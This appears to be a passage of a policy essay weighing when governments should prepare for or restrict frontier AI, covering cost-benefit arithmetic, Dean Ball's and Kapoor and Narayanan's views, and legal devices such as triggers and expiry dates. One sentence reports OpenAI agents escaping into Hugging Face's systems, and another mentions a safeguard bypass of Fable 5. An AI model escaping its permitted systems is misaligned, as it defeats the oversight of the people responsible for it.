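The nearly unlimited budget is harder to justify. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money, the other 5% would repay its cost "a thousand times over". A $100 million measure would then need an expected benefit of $100 billion, or $2 trillion in the 5% of cases where it helps. A small improvement in government testing may not make that much difference, however important the technology is. But the measure would break even with a benefit of only $2 billion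 in those cases, which is the damage from two incidents just large enough to count as catastrophic under the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A case for spending much more than today therefore doesn't need a thousandfold return.

The second assumption, uncertainty, is a good reason to keep rules flexible, but it also makes it harder to know which capacity to build. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five earlier proposals, including the 2023 blueprint by Anderljung and colleagues. The proposals differed on which techniques reduce risk, but all five relied on sharing information and on some framework for managing risk. Four assumed that the government already had enough technical talent, and four assumed that capable outside auditors existed. The paper recommends investing in such shared requirements, which is close to what Winter and Bullock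 want. It leaves timing out of the comparison because the proposals rarely discussed what should come first.

Uncertainty also varies by subject. Several groups have measured how well models can hack, but there is much less public evidence on biological weapons. Uncertainty is therefore a weaker reason to delay rules on hacking than it was in 2024.

The third assumption has held up well as a prediction. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration had preferred light regulation, and only ten days earlier the president had signed an order making government vetting of new models voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). But "some oversight" could mean a secret letter as easily as a well-run agency, so the assumption supports preparation only if prepared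 oversight is better than improvised oversight.

The June order also complicates the fourth assumption, because it took effect within hours. The US government already had enough power to interrupt access to a closed model, but it had no settled way to decide whether it should, and good judgement about that takes longer to develop than the power to act.

Even if all four assumptions are true, the conclusion depends on how burdensome the measures are. *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of the essay, concedes that some safety measures hold back innovation. Winter and Bullock chose measures they think barely do so. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. If fifty companies, many of them small, could build models covered by the rule, the total burden would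 be larger and the agency would have ten times as many reports to read.

A harder problem is that some options are lost by waiting, including the chance to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. Winter and Bullock write much more about the theft of weights than about their publication. If an agency knew that a model could guide a novice through making a virus but had no power to delay the model's release, it could only warn people. Preparation for that danger would have to include a power to act, even if officials never used it.

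### Acting early or late

Governments have to decide before they know whether the danger is real, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | The danger proves real | The danger does not prove real |
|---|---|---|
| The government acts early | Staff, tests and powers are ready, though some don't fit the problem | Public money is wasted; any restrictions have cost people useful products |
| The government acts late | People suffer harm that it might have prevented, and hurried orders may be too broad | Almost nothing is lost |

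"Acting early" can mean preparing or restricting, and the two have very different costs. Suppose that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage if nobody had prepared. Five years of preparation cost $0.5 billion and would prevent half of the damage. A strict rule costs $3 billion in lost research and products and would prevent $9 billion of it. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected gains in billions of dollars are:

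preparation: 5p − 0.5

strict rule: 9p − 3

Preparation is worthwhile if p is above 10%. The strict rule is worthwhile if p is above 33%, but it is better than preparation only if p is above about 63%. If p is between 10% and about 63%, the government should prepare but hold off on the strict rule, as Winter and Bullock recommend.

But if the damage were much larger, say $1 trillion, and everything else stayed the same, the strict rule would be better than preparation at any probability above about 0.6%. This precautionary argument is stronger for a pandemic than for most cyberattacks, although strict rules may also cost more than $3 billion, for instance if they delay a vaccine.

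The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a government can undo them. It can't reverse deaths or the publication of weights. If it hires testers it doesn't need, it can stop paying them, though it won't recover the salaries already paid. It can also lift a restriction. The Commerce Department revoked the June order after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). But defenders didn't regain the time they had lost, and Mayer Brown notes that the government's action created uncertainty for the whole cloud-computing and AI industry.

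Restrictions are often harder to remove in practice than in law. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are "stickier" than people expect. This supports their preference for preparation over early rules, but it also means governments should be careful about any new powers they create while preparing.

### Dean Ball's case for waiting

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Dean Ball, who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 as premature. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, Ball argued that legislators could write a better law once they had evidence of catastrophic risk. To think that this would be too late, he wrote, a person had to believe all of the following:

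- Models will jump from doing little harm to being able to cause catastrophes, such as $500 million in damage.
- Those models will be out of control, because someone publishes them, guards them badly or builds them for malicious purposes.
- Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the jump plausible but the rest unlikely. He doubted that companies such as Meta and Mistral would knowingly publish a model with catastrophic abilities, and pointed out that a closed provider can detect misuse and cut off the user. He also expected governments to react strongly to a real threat, as they had in the pandemic.

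Two years later, the evidence is mixed. Hacking ability did jump in the spring of 2026, and Moonshot published a model of similar strength about seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That doesn't prove Moonshot's model could do $500 million of damage, but it does show that a capable company was willing to publish it. The seven-month gap was also near the low end of how long Ball expected governments to take to respond.

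As Ball had predicted, governments were not indifferent. By early May, a month after the Mythos announcement, the White House was reportedly planning to vet models before release. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discusses how Mythos had changed the administration's view of AI risk. But the policies that followed were a voluntary scheme and a disputed export order. Winter and Bullock's main answer to people who would wait is that a government can react quickly and still react badly. They add that if officials start building capacity only when the danger is unmistakable, the best time for a proportionate response will probably have passed.

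Ball has also moved closer to their position. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, written after he left the White House in 2025, he accepts that the evidence of danger in hacking and synthetic biology justifies modest action. He would require large developers to publish how they test for and reduce such risks, but would not tell them which methods to use. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

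Ball told 80,000 Hours that he still worries that early attempts to control AI will lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent. Winter and Bullock share this concern about detailed rules. Their remaining disagreement with Ball is mostly about whether a government can build strong agencies without eventually getting the rules he fears.

### The cost of extraordinary measures

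In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticise "extraordinary" government intervention. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of expected harm, burdens people not directly responsible for it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The table applies these criteria to four American measures.

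| Measure | Restricts activity because of expected harm | Burdens people who aren't directly responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money and staff for CAISI, voted by Congress | No | No | No |
| Confidential reports required by a federal law | Hardly | A little | No |
| A power in federal law to delay a model's release | Yes | Yes | No |
| The June 2026 export order | Yes | Yes | Largely |

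By these criteria, most of the proposals in *Radical Optionality* aren't extraordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan say people on both sides of the debate already agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They also think voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time.

Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly concerned that a government that relies on keeping models scarce will need ever stronger controls, because models spread within months. It might begin by restricting a few closed models, then restrict open-weight models, and later limit what researchers can publish or where they can work. They want anyone who favours such controls to say at what point they would stop adding more. Winter and Bullock set limits on what governments should do now, but not on what governments might do once they decide the danger has arrived.

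History gives some support to both sides. The US government used to control the publication of encryption software, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. After it relaxed those controls, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that society has accepted some lasting increases in government power, such as the FBI surveillance that grew after terrorists began using dynamite.

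Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person can. These tools have been free for years, and defenders came to rely on them. The example is reassuring about models that find flaws, but less so about models that can carry out a whole attack without human help. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change may be painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

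Resilience also depends on a government that can do its ordinary work well, which they admit the US government struggles to do. Hospitals need warnings from someone who has tested the latest models, and DNA sellers need rules that someone enforces. Much of the capacity Winter and Bullock want would therefore help with resilience too. The two pairs of authors differ more over powers to stop a release, which carry the greatest risk of escalation.

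### Other ways preparation could go wrong

**The law may fit the wrong technology.** The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on models. It covers deaths and serious injuries, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* applies this definition to the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Only the last category plausibly covers the escape, although a regulator would want to hear about just this kind of event. Winter and Bullock propose letting agencies update definitions, which helps only if legislators give them power over the right definitions.

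**Large companies may shape the agency.** OpenAI and Anthropic didn't object in principle to the abandoned reporting rule, and some leading companies have asked for audits. Winter and Bullock take this as a sign that the burden is light. It could also mean that the measures suit large companies, which already have compliance staff. Hiring is another route for influence, since the people best able to test a model often come from the companies that make such models and may want to go back. The essay answers four objections at length, but not this one. Bullock discussed "industry convenience concerns" in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. The audits and whistleblower protections in the essay would help expose an agency's capture by industry but wouldn't prevent it.

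**Governments may abuse their powers.** Winter and Bullock discuss the worry that regulators given new powers will imagine problems to use them on. They reply that collecting information and testing models are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. If there were a one-in-ten chance that officials would impose a needless $5 billion restriction when the danger wasn't real, the probability of real danger would have to be above 18%, instead of 10%, for preparation in the earlier example to be worthwhile.

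The June order is a useful test of their reply. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the order as a last resort. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a serious way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic denied that the problem was serious. The Defense Department was already in a separate dispute with the company, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process for such decisions.

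The Commerce Department used existing export law for the June order, without any new AI agency, so refusing to build capacity doesn't protect companies from arbitrary action. But Winter and Bullock's safeguard is weak against pressure from the White House, because they count it among the supervisors. A reader of Bullock's article added that on June 29 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. This may make it harder to insulate a new agency from politics. Winter and Bullock concede that there is no complete solution. They suggest, among other things, letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

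**Unused capacity may decay.** Testers leave, tests go out of date, and legislators cut the budget of an office that hasn't prevented any visible disaster. Winter and Bullock say their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled, but they don't explain how to keep an agency effective during a long quiet period. Their proposal to start collecting reports and testing models now partly addresses this, because people who do a job regularly stay good at it. A legal power that goes unused for five years is more vulnerable, since people may not notice that no staff remain to use it.

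### Powers with built-in limits

Legislators can create a power early and still limit when and how officials use it. Four legal devices do this in different ways.

A **trigger** keeps a power dormant until a stated event occurs. In 2018, Congress let agencies set "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security, and Commerce cited this provision in its June letter to Anthropic. The wording requires no particular test result or level of danger, so officials can decide for themselves that the condition is met, and the trigger does little to keep the power dormant. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but applied its order to all foreign nationals, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

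The bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan has a narrower trigger. If an independent verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the necessary tests don't exist yet, although it supports the bill. A verifier who can't measure the danger may never make the finding an attorney general needs to go to court. It would be safer to set the trigger at an earlier warning sign, such as a model that helps novices with several steps of making a pathogen, and to have staff in place before that sign appears.

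An **expiry date** ends a power unless legislators renew it. Ball's 2025 proposal applies one to a restraint on regulation, barring states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. The ban would then end automatically, but companies' disclosure duties would continue. Congress put an expiry date on the law that supports sharing information about cyberattacks, and some companies may share less while they wait to see whether it will be renewed. Expiry dates work best where a legislature can make decisions on time. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count, so a useful power could disappear because Congress was busy or divided.

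A **revisable threshold** lets an agency change who has to comply without a new law. California's SB 1047 had a fixed threshold, covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had signed the bill, California would have needed another law to change the figure. An earlier draft had been easier to update, and legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. Start-ups would lose that reassurance if an agency could lower the threshold.

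The EU's AI Act leaves much of the definition of models with systemic risk to the regulator. But the regulator can't change the Act's focus from models to companies, so it still has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The power to adjust a numerical threshold doesn't help much if the threshold applies to the wrong thing. In the United States, the Supreme Court has limited how much Congress can leave to agencies, so a broad power to redefine a law's scope might not survive a legal challenge.

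A **mandatory review** makes officials examine at set times whether a rule still works. The AI Act requires several, and Winter and Bullock note that commentators have praised these requirements. But a review doesn't change the law by itself. If one found that the definition of a serious incident didn't suit models, legislators would still have to amend the Act. Reviews can also be too infrequent, since open-weight models could catch up several times between reviews held every two years. Legislators could make a restriction lapse unless the regulator publishes its review on time, though a regulator short of staff might then lose a power it still needed.
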